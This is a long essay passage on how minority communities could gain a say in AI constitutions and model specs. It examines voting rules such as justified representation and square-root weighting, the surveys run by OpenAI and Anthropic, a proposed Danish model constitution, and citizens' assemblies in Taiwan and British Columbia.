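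The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* notes that groups need not come from an algorithm, and that organisers could define them by people's responses to hand-picked statements. Organisers could stretch the rule this way by including the statement "I belong to this people" and counting everyone who agrees as a group. The rule would still satisfy anonymity, because voters would mark their membership on the ballot. But outsiders could also agree with the statement, and twenty-one of them could outnumber the real members. Checking names against a list could prevent that, but it would break anonymity again.

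Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, are unsure whether a process for setting AI values should satisfy anonymity. They argue that an AI system may affect some people much more than others, and that those people may deserve more consideration, which anonymity forbids. They add that a system that ignored everybody would satisfy anonymity perfectly. Both points are sound, and they show that anonymity is at best one part of fairness. But without anonymity, somebody must decide who is more affected and by how much. Bachmann and colleagues want that decision to be democratic too, and suggest a deliberative council with expert advisers, though the council would need a voting rule of its own.

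### A guarantee that honesty can satisfy

Voting theorists have studied how to represent minorities without naming them. Bachmann and colleagues point out that choosing a constitution is like electing a committee, with statements as the candidates and the chosen ones as the winners. They note that Collective Constitutional AI has none of the formal guarantees that theorists have worked out for committee elections.

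An example in *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) shows why a guarantee is needed. If 51 per cent of participants agree with one set of statements and 49 per cent with another, a list of the most popular statements will contain only the first set, leaving nearly half the participants unrepresented. Polis separately picks out statements typical of each cluster, but Halpern and colleagues observe that this procedure does not rigorously guarantee representation.

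The basic standard is justified representation. When n voters choose k winners, a group of at least n/k voters deserves a winner if all its members approve of the same candidate. The standard requires that at least one member of every such group approves of at least one winner.

If the 1,002 participants in 2023 had marked every statement they approved of, and 75 statements were to win, any 14 voters who approved of the same statement would be a protected group, because 1,002 divided by 75 is 13.4. Fourteen members of a people who all wanted the chatbot to respect the winter rule would qualify. But the standard requires only that one of the fourteen approve of a winning statement, and one of them is almost certain to approve of a statement that the AI should be honest. The fourteen could therefore count as represented even if the constitution left out the winter rule.

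Extended justified representation requires more for larger groups. If 27 voters all approve of the same two statements, at least one of them must approve of two or more winners. If 134 voters all approve of the same ten, at least one must approve of ten or more winners. Winning statements about honesty, kindness and accuracy would satisfy these requirements too. The guarantee is useful in the 51–49 example, where the two sides have nothing in common, but it gives little protection to a community that agrees with the rest of the country about most things.

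Proportional approval voting, a standard rule that meets both guarantees, shows why. It picks the set of winners with the highest total score, where each voter contributes 1 for the first winner she approves of, 1/2 for the next, 1/3 for the one after that, and so on. Suppose each of the twenty voters already approves of 60 winning statements. A statement that only they want would add 20 × 1/61, or 0.33, to the total. A more popular statement, wanted by 900 people who already approve of 70 winners, would add 900 × 1/71, or 12.7. The twenty have already done well on a simple count of approved statements, so the voting rule gives each of them little weight for the next one. It doesn't account for the winter rule meaning more to them than the other sixty statements.

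It is possible to find sets of statements that approximately meet these standards even when each person votes on only a small fraction of the statements. Halpern and colleagues did so on real data from Polis and Reddit, using a method that decides which statements to show the next participants based on earlier votes.

Committee members who disagree can argue, bargain and vote, but opposing statements in a constitution give a model contradictory instructions. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists what someone must still decide: "whose principles, which conflicts, and what tie-breakers?" A proportional rule would have admitted more of the disagreements that Anthropic's method dropped, leaving the company with more conflicts to settle during training.

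These standards are also about getting a statement into the constitution, while the twenty voters mainly want to keep one out. The proportional veto principle, which the economist Hervé Moulin proposed in 1981 and Blair and colleagues cite, comes closer to what these voters need. It lets any group of voters strike out a share of the options slightly smaller than its share of the electorate, so twenty voters in 1,000 could strike out five of 275 statements. Moulin devised it for choosing one option from many, so someone would have to adapt it to choosing a whole constitution, but it satisfies anonymity and needs no list of members.

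For the same reason, any twenty voters who disliked the community could strike five of the statements that protect it. The 20,000 speakers in the earlier example would have about two voters in a sample of 1,000, too few to strike any. An anonymous rule can protect a minority that is big enough and votes together, whether or not it is a community. A community of two in a thousand is too small for that, so it needs a rule that names it.

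### Counting by seats

Suppose the organisers name three groups, of 900, 90 and 10 people, and each group's delegates vote together. A proposal normally passes with more than half the votes.

| Rule | Votes of the three groups | Who can pass a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional seats | 90, 9 and 1 | The 900 alone |
| Equal seats | 1, 1 and 1 | Any two groups |
| Square-root weights | 30, 9.5 and 3.2 | The 900 alone |
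| Double majority of people and groups | 1, 1 and 1, plus a count of people | The 900 with either of the others |
| A veto for every group | No weights needed | Only all three together |

If the smallest group is ten people in 1,000, proportional representation entitles it to one seat on a body of about 100, which gives it a voice but no power. On a smaller body it may not have a voice either, since its share of a twelve-person panel would be about an eighth of a seat.

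Equal seats overcorrect, because the groups of 90 and 10 could join forces and 100 people would outvote 900. If each group instructs its delegate by majority vote, 46 people in the group of 90 and six in the group of 10 could decide a question for all 1,000. An organiser who used equal seats would need a reason to think that the three groups deserve an equal say as groups, because equal seats give individuals unequal influence.

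In 1946 Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and mathematician, proposed a compromise for an assembly of nations, in which each nation's voting power would be proportional to the square root of its population. Although nations would cast the votes, his aim was to give every individual the same chance of affecting the final decision. If the members of a group vote independently and are each as likely to say yes as no, the chance that one member's vote settles the group's position falls with the square root of the group's size. It is about 25 per cent in a group of 10, 8 per cent in a group of 90 and 3 per cent in a group of 900. A member of the largest group is therefore nine or ten times less likely to sway her delegate than a member of the smallest, so her delegate needs nine or ten times the voting power to make up for it.

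Square-root weighting does not achieve Penrose's aim with only three groups of such different sizes. Weights of 30, 9.5 and 3.2 give the largest group 70 per cent of the total, so it wins every vote and nobody in the smaller groups can affect a decision. The method comes closer to his aim when there are many groups and none dominates. Here the organisers could require 71 per cent of the weight to pass a proposal, which would force the largest group to find a partner.

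The square-root rule also assumes that members vote independently, and members of a cohesive people do not. If 90 people voted by tossing coins, the two sides would typically differ by about eight votes, so a weight of 9.5 is a fair measure of the net support behind their delegate. But people who share customs, teachers and a stake in the outcome may all vote the same way. Their delegate then has the support of all 90 but still has a weight of 9.5. The reasoning behind the square root also no longer applies, because one member's vote is unlikely to decide the group's position when everyone else already agrees.

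Correcting for cohesion would help the smaller groups when the majority is divided. If the 900 split 500 to 400 in favour of a proposal, their net support is 100, which a united 90 on the other side would nearly cancel. But if the 900 are as united as the smaller groups, they get a weight of 900 by the same argument, and seats are proportional again.

A double majority requires both a majority of the people and a majority of the groups. Switzerland amends its constitution this way, with the cantons as the groups. In the example, the 900 could no longer act alone, and the two smaller groups could not impose anything on them. But the 900 need only one other group to agree. If a proposal concerns the sacred stories of the ten, the 900 can pass it by winning over the 90, who may have no stake in the matter, even if all ten object.

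Only a veto protects the ten against such an alliance, but it has the most serious drawbacks of any protection in the table. If the group of ten decides by majority, six people could block the other 994. If the veto covered every subject, each group could also block an unrelated rule, such as one on self-harm, to win a concession on something else. Limiting the veto to the group's own stories would reduce this risk, but people would then argue about which questions concern those stories.

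Caputo's own proposal would protect minorities without giving them a veto. It borrows from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin and suggests adding higher principles for how a model should balance the others, including when respect for majority opinion should give way to basic rights. For example, a principle that the model must follow a community's customs about its sacred texts could rank above the principle of being as helpful as possible. The community would then not need to win a vote each time the question came up. But somebody has to write the higher principles and decide which rights are basic, and if the 900 do it alone, the ten will depend on their goodwill.

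A further complication with vetoing an AI model's rule is that the chatbot still answers the next user, drawing on its training data and whatever other principles apply. In ordinary legislation, the old law usually remains in force when a new one fails to pass. Suppose the ten object to a rule that lets the chatbot summarise their stories, because they think even a summary reveals too much. If they veto the rule without replacing it, the chatbot may go on telling the stories in full. Excluding a statement through group-aware consensus has the same limitation, because it only keeps words out of the constitution. An agreement that gives a community a veto would therefore have to specify what the chatbot does in the meantime, for example that it declines to tell the stories until the community has approved a rule.

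## Does polling people in many countries give peoples a say?

Only Americans could vote in Collective Constitutional AI, although people in most of the world use Claude. OpenAI polled a wider public in 2025, when it asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries how its models should answer difficult questions. It changed the Model Spec in response. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) starts from the view that no single person or institution should define how an ideal AI behaves for everyone.

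### A thousand people in nineteen countries

About a third of the participants lived in the United States. The rest lived in Mexico, South Africa, the Netherlands, Chile, Britain, India, Kenya, Japan and elsewhere, and participants originally came from more than 50 countries. They could explain their choices in their native language, but they all had to be able to read English. In Britain that requirement excludes hardly anyone. In Mexico or Japan it selects a minority who probably have more schooling and more foreign contacts than their neighbours. In Kenya or India it excludes people who read only a local language, who may be the most likely to follow customs that an American developer has never heard of.

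OpenAI showed participants invented prompts on which reasonable people might want different answers, rather than asking them to read the whole Spec. Each prompt came with four AI-written replies meant to cover a range of opinions. Participants ranked the replies and explained their ranking. They also rated a list of criteria for a good reply, and could add their own. Each person did this for between 5 and 20 prompts.

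OpenAI compared these rankings with its own rules by building a Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model that ranked the same replies by how well they followed the Spec. Participants' rankings agreed with the model's about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and disagreement was concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

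That 80 per cent may overstate how much people agree with the Spec. OpenAI warns that the ranker had already been trained on data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. If the training made it favour answers people like, the Spec would appear closer to people's views than it is.

The average can also hide a dissenting country, much as a national poll can hide a small community. If 80 per cent of 50 participants in one country preferred one reply, but 90 per cent of everyone else preferred a second, 86.5 per cent of the whole sample would prefer the second. If the ranker also preferred the second reply, the prompt would appear to be a success for the Spec.

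### From rankings to rules

OpenAI used two methods to find possible changes to the Spec where the participants and the ranker disagreed most. In one, a reasoning model analyzed the disagreements, drafted changes and kept those that made the ranker agree more with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, then had a model check whether the participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher caught things that the automated method missed, such as that participants would value a model that noticed indirect signs of suicidal intent. But a researcher could not read every response to a much larger survey.

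OpenAI's staff then reviewed the proposals against safety policy, product changes already under way and risks that a ranking exercise could not reveal. Nobody checked the final proposals with the participants, so OpenAI does not know whether it had understood their views correctly. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) summarises the main outcomes.

| What participants favoured | What OpenAI did | OpenAI's reason |
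|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience, on any topic | Clarified that the Spec allows it | The Spec's wording had been ambiguous |
| More political content tailored to particular audiences | Kept its restrictions | Risk of individual targeting on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred a change | More research and product work needed |

The clarified wording appears in the Model Spec that OpenAI (2025) published that October. It allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience" but forbids content designed to manipulate the views of particular people or demographic groups. Neither users nor developers can override this rule, because it is at the "root" level. OpenAI had warned that public input was less likely to change rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy, and it was willing to clarify this one but not to relax it.

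OpenAI was therefore free to refuse even something that participants broadly supported. The refusal may have protected communities, because a campaign that can tailor its messages can target a single ethnic or religious minority. Participants ranked replies to individual prompts, and OpenAI points out that the task did not require them to consider such effects. But the company acted on its own judgement and had not asked any of these minorities whether they wanted the rule.

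This round dealt only with preferences that participants shared. OpenAI left their disagreements for future research, and accepts that these reveal "cultural divides where no single default will satisfy everyone".

### Seventeen people per prompt

Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, returned to the same survey to find out why people ranked the replies as they did. They published about 15,000 of the criteria that participants had rated or written, covering 986 prompts. The full version of the dataset includes criteria that contradict each other. The core version keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt. Hitzig and colleagues concede that the core version often reflects the dominant perspectives among participants.

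One of the prompts is about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The full version's criteria include leaving out moral and religious commentary unless the user requests it, pointing out patriarchal power, and explaining the practice's Islamic context. The core version calls for a neutral tone, cited evidence, simple analogies and some mention of gender equality, but drops the Islamic context. Many readers would find the remaining list reasonable, but hardly anyone from rural Senegal could have helped write it, since the survey required English and Senegal's official language is French.

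In another prompt, a parent wants help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". The core criteria tell the model to avoid expressing personal opinions and to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many religious communities reject that moral claim. The core list doesn't mention this disagreement, but a model that followed the list would take a side in it.

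Hitzig and colleagues suggest using the full data to report results for subgroups. That would be difficult for any single prompt, because an average of only about 17 people judged each one. If a third of them lived in the United States, the other eleven or so were spread over 18 countries. Researchers could pool many prompts on one subject to compare the larger countries, but a small people would still have too few participants.

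The team also tested whether the criteria predicted how people would rank new replies. It recruited 982 people, including 297 newcomers from 31 countries. When two replies had different scores, individual participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 per cent of the time. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75 per cent of pairs, partly because random differences between people cancel out when rankings are combined. But averaging also cancels lasting differences between cultures, so a score can predict the crowd's preferences well and still mispredict those of a community within it.

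OpenAI does not seem to have run another global survey on the Spec since then. In October 2026, it reorganised the document around five values, including honesty, human agency and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need good judgement in situations that their instructions do not cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new text includes a default on following relevant social norms. If a user in the capital asks for one of the winter stories from the earlier example, the model will have to judge whether the relevant norms are the user's or the elders'.

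### Would several defaults settle cultural disagreements?

A default is how a model behaves when neither the user nor the developer of an application has told it otherwise. OpenAI's 2025 study mentions that future work could define several defaults, each for a different system of values. A country or a people could then have a chatbot that follows its customs without building its own model.

So far OpenAI has explored this mainly on a country-by-country basis. Its *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that uses the local curriculum and teaching methods. A localised ChatGPT may differ in language or tone, but not in the substance or balance of the facts it presents. If local law requires the model to leave something out, it must tell the user what type of information is missing and why.

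These limits make it harder for a government to turn a local version into propaganda, but they also restrict what a people could ask for. For example, a rule against retelling a sacred story changes the substance of an answer, so it is unclear whether OpenAI would accept it as localisation.

Setting defaults by country also leaves the choice to whoever speaks for the country. More than a quarter of Estonia's population speaks Russian as a first language, and Estonia's government decides what the national curriculum teaches these Russian speakers. The Kurds, who have no state, live mainly in Turkey, Iraq, Iran and Syria. The defaults for those four countries might each treat Kurdish history differently, and Kurds might not have written any of them.

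OpenAI could instead let users choose a default by language or community, so that a Kurdish user could get answers that suited her customs wherever she lived. But many disputes concern the people an answer describes, who may not be the ones asking. The 20,000 speakers in the earlier example already know the winter rule and need the chatbot to respect it when outsiders ask. A separate default for the community wouldn't help, because outsiders would still be using the national one. The community would need influence over everyone's default, but only on the subject of its stories.

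### Eighty thousand interviews

Anthropic has consulted far more people than OpenAI. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, reports interviews that a version of Claude held with 80,508 people in 159 countries. The interviews were in 70 languages, so people who could not read English could take part. Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account during one week in December 2025. This excluded people who had never used Claude, even if Claude often described their community to others.

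The interviewer asked what people would want AI to do if they could wave a magic wand, and whether AI had ever taken a step towards that. It also asked how AI might develop in ways that went against their values. It adapted its follow-up questions to each person's answers. Claude then sorted the interviews into categories.

Anthropic found that concern about how society governs AI came up in 18 per cent of interviews in North America and 12 per cent in East Asia, where people worried more about losing the ability to think for themselves. Such comparisons depend on the quality of the samples. About 38,000 participants, nearly half the total, were from North America and Western Europe. About 2,000, or 2.5 per cent, were from sub-Saharan Africa, which has about 15 per cent of the world's population. Two thousand interviews are enough to learn what African users of Claude hope for, but those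 users are not a representative sample of Africans.

The questions were also too broad to settle how Claude should behave. About 12 per cent of participants worried that AI was too restricted, and 11 per cent that it was too permissive or agreeable. Anthropic cannot tell from those figures which requests Claude should refuse. The company writes that the interviews inform how it builds Claude. It also says they confirmed the importance of existing work and suggested new research, including a study of users' wellbeing. It reports no change to Claude's constitution or any other norm because of them. OpenAI's survey had about one-eightieth as many participants, but it led the company to change some wording in the Model Spec.

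### A constitution in a nation's name

In November 2026, Beltoft and colleagues at the University of Southern Denmark proposed a different starting point, a "living constitution" for sovereign models. These are open-source models that a country develops for its own public. The researchers use Denmark as their example.

Beltoft and colleagues favour the national setting because of accountability. They argue that commercial models are "fully accountable nowhere" because developers design them for use everywhere, without any one country's laws or democratic traditions in mind. A national programme has a clear mandate and a defined public. Denmark also has a constitution, rules of public administration and an ombudsman, whose principles the drafters could turn into provisions for a model. Companies do have a legitimacy problem. When Anthropic surveyed Americans in 2026, only 15 per cent trusted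 AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. But this doesn't show that people in general, or members of a minority, would trust their government more.

The drafting would run in a cycle. The first text would draw on existing sources, such as a 2016 survey of 300,000 Danes, professional ethics, and Danish and European law. Citizens could then propose new provisions or challenge old ones, and a deliberative body, ideally of developers and citizens, would decide on these proposals and challenges. The text would record where each provision came from and who wrote it. The drafters would test and revise the text, and the body would return to disputed provisions at scheduled reviews.

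Each provision would have one of three labels. It would be "settled" if no serious objection remains, "underdetermined" if a question is deliberately left to the setting in which people use the model, and "contested" if a minority wording appears beside the main one. Beltoft and colleagues leave the model's handling of contested provisions to training and deployment. The model might describe several positions, hand the question to a human, or follow the main wording by default and the minority wording in settings where that fits. The last option would put several defaults in one constitution.

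Beltoft and colleagues tested the process in a computer simulation with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50. Developers held half the seats, and a lottery among the citizens filled the rest. A run passed if no more than a tenth of the adopted provisions were harmful. With 55 per cent of citizens pushing for harmful provisions, at least 95 per cent of runs passed. When developers held three-quarters of the seats, almost no harmful provisions were adopted in the typical run, however many citizens pushed for them. Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that this split would reduce citizens' real power.

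However, the simulation assumed that every developer was honest, so it is unsurprising that more developers made the committee safer. It also gave each provision a fixed label, harmful or not harmful, for committee members to detect. A rule about sacred stories has no label that both the elders and the rest of the country would accept.

For a minority, the weakest point is the decision to label a provision contested. In the simulation, at least half the committee had to vote that a disagreement was genuine, so a minority would need votes from the majority to have its objection printed. Simulated members who acted in good faith judged this correctly 90 per cent of the time. The model had no separate communities, so it could not show whether a committee drawn mostly from one culture would recognise another culture's objections as reliably. Even with no bad actors, the committee granted only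 82 per cent of the genuine claims, and 465 items were still waiting when a run ended.

Denmark shows why it matters where the nation's boundary lies. The proposal does not mention Greenland or the Faroe Islands, which belong to the Danish kingdom but have their own parliaments and languages. Greenland has about 57,000 people, just under 1 per cent of the kingdom's population. If a lottery across the whole kingdom filled 25 citizen seats, the chance that no Greenlander got one would be about four in five. A lottery covering only Denmark would exclude Greenlanders, yet Danish public bodies might still use the model to answer questions about them.

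Beltoft and colleagues admit that whoever designs the procedure makes choices that no democratic process has authorised. A parliament could reduce that problem by commissioning the constitution, which gives the national design an advantage over a company's survey. But a parliament's authority would be less persuasive to a people that claims self-determination, because such a people disputes the state's right to decide for it.

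### What a disagreement would have to trigger

A country quota fixes how many participants come from each country, so the sample can't come mostly from the countries where recruiting is easiest. OpenAI would have needed a larger survey to learn much about each country from a quota. If it had divided 1,000 participants equally among 19 countries, each country would have had about 53 people and a margin of error of 13 or 14 percentage points either way. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take about 385 people per country, or about 7,300 in all.

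Even a survey of that size would count people as residents of states. It would record Kurds as residents of Turkey or Iraq, and speakers of a small language would be a tiny share of a national sample. If the questions were only in English, the survey would miss most of the people who have the fewest other ways to reach the developer. Translation would fix the language problem. Organisers could also set quotas for peoples within countries, but somebody would first have to decide who belonged to each people.

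Better sampling would make the poll more accurate, but a people has a say only if its disagreement obliges the developer to act. OpenAI's process responded to disagreements between participants and the Spec, but it required nothing when one country's participants disagreed with everyone else. A developer could commit in advance to a response. For instance, if most participants from a country or people rejected a rule that the rest accepted, the developer would not make the rule a worldwide default until it had dealt with the objection.

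If the dispute were about how a chatbot should speak to the people's own members, a separate default for them might be enough. But if it were about how chatbots everywhere portray that people, the developer would have to negotiate with them and agree on how the model should behave in the meantime.

Survey respondents could not conduct those negotiations. If 40 of 53 Kenyan participants rejected a rule, the developer would have good reason to think there was a problem in Kenya. But none of the 40 would have the authority to accept a compromise for Kenya, let alone for the Maasai or the Luo. The developer would need to negotiate with a representative whom the people had authorised, and who should be able to raise an objection without waiting for a survey to detect it. A people of 20,000 might otherwise wait indefinitely, since a random sample of 1,000 from the whole world would probably include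 none of its members.

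## What do alignment assemblies add to a poll?

Some alignment assemblies let participants hear each other's reasons, whereas survey respondents rarely hear why anyone disagrees with them. An alignment assembly is a public process that gathers collective input on AI. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), Anthropic's partner in the 2023 vote, launched the idea in February of that year, according to Democracy Technologies' *Can alignment assemblies bring democracy to Silicon Valley*. CIP's *We should all get to decide what to do about AI* explains that "alignment" refers to bringing technology into line with collective values, and "assemblies" to bringing ordinary people together to talk about their needs, hopes and fears.

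The name "alignment assembly" covers very different processes. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* lists a consultation of policymakers from the Summit for Democracy, a ranking exercise with OpenAI, a project with Taiwan's government, and one with the Creative Commons Foundation on how AI companies use openly licensed work. It also lists Collective Constitutional AI, whose participants voted on each other's statements but never talked. An assembly therefore need not involve discussion or a representative sample.

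### A thousand Americans rank the risks

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) ran an assembly for OpenAI for two weeks in June 2023, with 1,000 Americans who matched the census by age, gender, income and region. Participants said what they would want to ensure in order to make AI safe for the public. According to CIP's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization Alignment Assembly Report* (2023), they used a wiki survey, a website where visitors choose between two statements at a time and can add their own. A statement's score depends on how often it beats the others, so the scores give some idea of what people put first. People cannot express those priorities on Polis, where they agree or disagree with one statement at a time.

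CIP wanted to find out which risks OpenAI and others should test models for. It did not ask people this directly because, according to co-founder Divya Siddarth, most people can say what worries them about a language model but not what tests they would design for it (quoted in Andresen, 2023, *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*).

CIP wrote 92 of the 136 statements and participants wrote the other 44, including the five that scored highest. The top statement was about people understanding what AI systems are and how they work, and it described relying on something they do not understand as "a huge concern". The second called for sufficient regulation. On average, statements about oversight, understanding and governance scored higher than statements about any type of risk, so the public's main answer was largely outside the question CIP had planned to ask. A fixed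 questionnaire containing only CIP's statements would have missed the five most popular ones. But participants could not reject the agenda itself. CIP removed a statement that humankind should not be dabbling in AI at all, because CIP could not act on it.

The ranking did little for small groups. If the two minority-language speakers expected in such a sample had always chosen a statement about their winter stories, and everyone else had split evenly on it, the statement would have won only 50.1 per cent of its contests.

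Six participants then met OpenAI staff at a roundtable. CIP had contacted the first few people who volunteered and checked that they were serious and available, so the six spoke only for themselves. They could explain their worries, which they could not do with a score. One woman who used ChatGPT every day compared it to satellite navigation, which has left people less able to remember their way around, and said she could see herself becoming dependent on ChatGPT in the same way.

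OpenAI had agreed to be a "committed audience", meaning it would attend the roundtable, consider the report and respond to it. In its response, it agreed that overreliance on AI needed more thorough evaluation and described work it was already doing, but it did not promise any particular test. Audrey Tang, who was Taiwan's first digital minister and belonged to the team that started CIP's assemblies, suggests a firmer arrangement in *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*. A developer would promise in advance to adopt an assembly's code of conduct if the process met agreed standards.

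### An afternoon of discussion in Taiwan

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs commissioned an assembly with much more discussion, which met online on 23 March 2024. National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University organised it with Stanford University (Liu, 2024, *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*). They used deliberative polling, in which researchers survey a sample of the public, give participants balanced information and time to discuss it, and then survey them again.

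Tang presents the assembly as a response to scams that use deepfakes (AI-generated images or videos of real people). In *Communal AI for a Plural World* (2025), Tang recalls texting 200,000 random numbers to ask what people should do together about deepfake fraud. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly* describes a broader agenda, with four discussion questions that did not mention scams. Participants discussed how large online platforms should use AI to protect information integrity, and whether the platforms or the government should take the lead.

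The 200,000 texts produced 1,760 valid replies, a rate of less than 1%. The organisers selected people from these replies by age, gender and region, and tried to match the share of the workforce that uses a computer or the internet at work. They also recruited some digital professionals separately. 447 people took part on the day, in 44 groups of about ten, and 436 of them completed the surveys both before and after the event.

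The participants were less typical of Taiwan than these steps suggest. The organisers aimed for 53.6 per cent to need a computer or the internet for work, but 92.7 per cent did, and about 88 per cent had at least a college degree. Nobody from the outlying islands of Kinmen and Matsu took part. The organisers planned to balance the totals by spreading the islands' share of the weighting over the other regions, but the results would still not include any islanders' opinions.

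Before the discussion, participants received an expert-reviewed briefing booklet and watched short videos. Stanford's software managed speaking times and the queue, prompted quieter people to contribute, and transcribed the discussion as it happened. Each group then chose two questions for a panel of eight experts. Tang adds that language models combined the groups' proposals in real time, though this is not in the ministry's report.

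Support for requiring platforms to disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content fell from about 83 per cent of participants before the discussion to 55.6 per cent afterwards. Support for suspending AI systems that violate information standards fell from about 90 to 83.5 per cent, while support for tools that detect AI-generated content rose by 2.6 points, to 89 per cent. More participants said afterwards that AI had a positive effect on their daily lives, and more also said that it had a negative one. The Ministry of Digital Affairs reports no comparison with people who did not take part, so the booklet or the experts may have caused these changes as much as the conversations did.

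Even after the discussion, the figures do not show what participants would have picked if they had to choose. Of the participants, 85.3 per cent agreed that the large platforms should bear the primary responsibility for information integrity, and 86.2 per cent agreed that the government should. At least 71 per cent must have agreed with both statements.

Tang reports that the final package won more than 85 per cent support across party lines and that the resulting legal amendments passed within months. Tang says the proposals included requiring digital signatures on advertisements, making platforms jointly liable for victims' full losses, and slowing connections to platforms that do not comply. The ministry's published survey results include no question about any of these proposals.

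The ministry itself claims less. It links the assembly to the cabinet's draft anti-fraud act, which would ban fraudulent content in online advertisements and require the advertisements to disclose deepfaked images of people. It describes the disclosure rule as "in line with public expectations". The assembly may well have helped the act pass, but the ministry does not attribute any clause to the participants.

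The result closest to AI norm-setting concerned tests for language models. Taiwan had set up a centre to evaluate AI products, and 87.9 per cent of participants wanted it to add information integrity to its criteria. In a meeting with the ministry that April, large international companies were positive about submitting their models to the centre. The new criterion would affect how the centre judges a model, but would not oblige the companies to change the model's constitution or training.

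### What a speaker could say at the table

Suppose the developer in the earlier example used Taiwan's format to decide about the winter stories, and one of the ten people in a group spoke the minority language. She could explain the winter rule to the other nine, who might have approved of retelling the stories only because they had never heard of the rule. Tang argues that people polled individually tend to say yes or no to a proposal, while groups of about ten move towards "maybe, if...". This group might agree to a summary that names the community's cultural centre, which a poll offering only "retell" and "do not retell" would have missed.

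She could also speak as a member of her community and say "we tell these only in winter". Her listeners would then learn that the objection is a shared custom and not one person's taste, which a vote would not show. But nobody in the community sent her. If she accepted the compromise about summaries, she would change her own answer to the final survey, and the other speakers would have no reason to feel bound by it.

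Participants in the other 43 groups would not hear her unless her group used one of its two questions to ask the experts about the stories. Everyone would then complete the final survey separately, and her answer would count once.

Taiwan's organisers gave digital practitioners 12 of the 44 groups to themselves. An organiser could do the same for speakers of a minority language, who could then work out a common position and choose their own questions for the experts. But then no other group would include a speaker who could explain the custom. Either way, the organiser would first have to get some speakers into the assembly.

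### The odds in a lottery

A fair lottery gives every person the same chance of a place, but a small community may easily end up with none. If the community makes up a share *p* of the population, the chance that a random draw of *n* people includes none of its members is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If an assembly of 160 people is chosen at random, the chance that it includes nobody from a community making up 1 per cent of the population is 0.99 to the power of 160, or about 20 per cent. Smaller communities are more likely to be left out.

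| Community's share of the population | No member among 160 | No member among 447 | No member among 1,000 | Draw needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 1% | Almost 0% | About 300 |
| 0.2% | 73% | 41% | 14% | About 1,500 |
| 0.02% | 97% | 91% | 82% | About 15,000 |

The 20,000 speakers are the community of 0.2 per cent. The bottom row roughly matches the Tao, an Indigenous people of about 5,000 who live mainly on an island off Taiwan's south-east coast. A random draw the size of the 2024 assembly would include no Tao about nine times in ten. The ministry's report does not give the number of Indigenous participants, and the organisers did not select participants by Indigenous status.

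Larger groups can lose out too, for reasons other than luck. In 2003 the Canadian province of British Columbia set up the British Columbia Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform to review its voting system. The assembly's *Making Every Vote Count* (2004) describes how staff wrote to 23,034 people from the voters' list, of whom 1,715 replied and 964 came to a local meeting. At the meetings, staff drew by lot one man and one woman for each of the 79 electoral districts from those who were still willing.

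The 158 members' files appeared to show that the draw had picked no Aboriginal people, although some had attended the meetings. Staff then contacted every member to check and found one who had recently discovered Métis ancestry, and one non-Aboriginal person who had legal Indian status through marriage.

Aboriginal people made up about 4 per cent of the province's population. Even if they were only 3 per cent of its adults, a fair draw of 158 from all adults would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of including none of them. More likely, few of them reached the final draw. People had to be on the voters' list, answer a letter, travel to a meeting and commit to months of weekends, and a lottery cannot correct for who drops out beforehand.

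The assembly's chair asked the government for permission to add two Aboriginal members. According to *History of the Citizens' Assembly*, published by the British Columbia Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform, the cabinet agreed on 10 December 2003, two days after the draw for the 158th member. Staff wrote to everyone who had attended a selection meeting but had not been selected, asking whether they had Aboriginal ancestry. They telephoned those who said yes to ask about their status and involvement in the Aboriginal community. The final pool consisted of members of bands (the local units of First Nations under Canadian law) and Métis associations, and people active in Aboriginal organisations. On 22 December, less than three weeks before the assembly first met, staff drew one man and one woman from this pool.

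The province therefore created two seats for Aboriginal people and filled them by lot. Staff decided whose ties to the community were strong enough, and no band or Métis association chose the two members or could recall them. The two made up 1.25 per cent of the 160-member assembly, well below Aboriginal people's share of the population. Nearly all of British Columbia's roughly 200 First Nations still had no member in the assembly.

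This assembly had much more power than those OpenAI and Taiwan took part in, because the government put the assembly's proposal for a new voting system to a referendum in 2005. That power made it more important who the members were, but no First Nation had a delegate.

### Assemblies inside a community

Tang also uses "alignment assembly" for a process held by a single community. TIME's *Audrey Tang* quotes Tang on communities, perhaps Indigenous nations, that feel the current path of AI harms them or commits "epistemic injustice", by which Tang means writing off a community's knowledge. In a longer transcript from PDIS, a digital innovation unit in Taiwan's government, Tang says such a community should be able to hold an alignment assembly and reach a rough consensus on how it expects AI to behave.

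Taiwan has 16 Indigenous nations with 42 language varieties between them. Tang wants each language community to own the data it collects and to use assemblies to draw up something like a code of conduct for AI that enters the community. A community could borrow a capability from another community's model, but Tang insists that the Indigenous community would decide this, not a national commission. The Taipei Times (2025) quotes Tang contrasting one sovereign model for the whole country with "civic AI trained by each language community".

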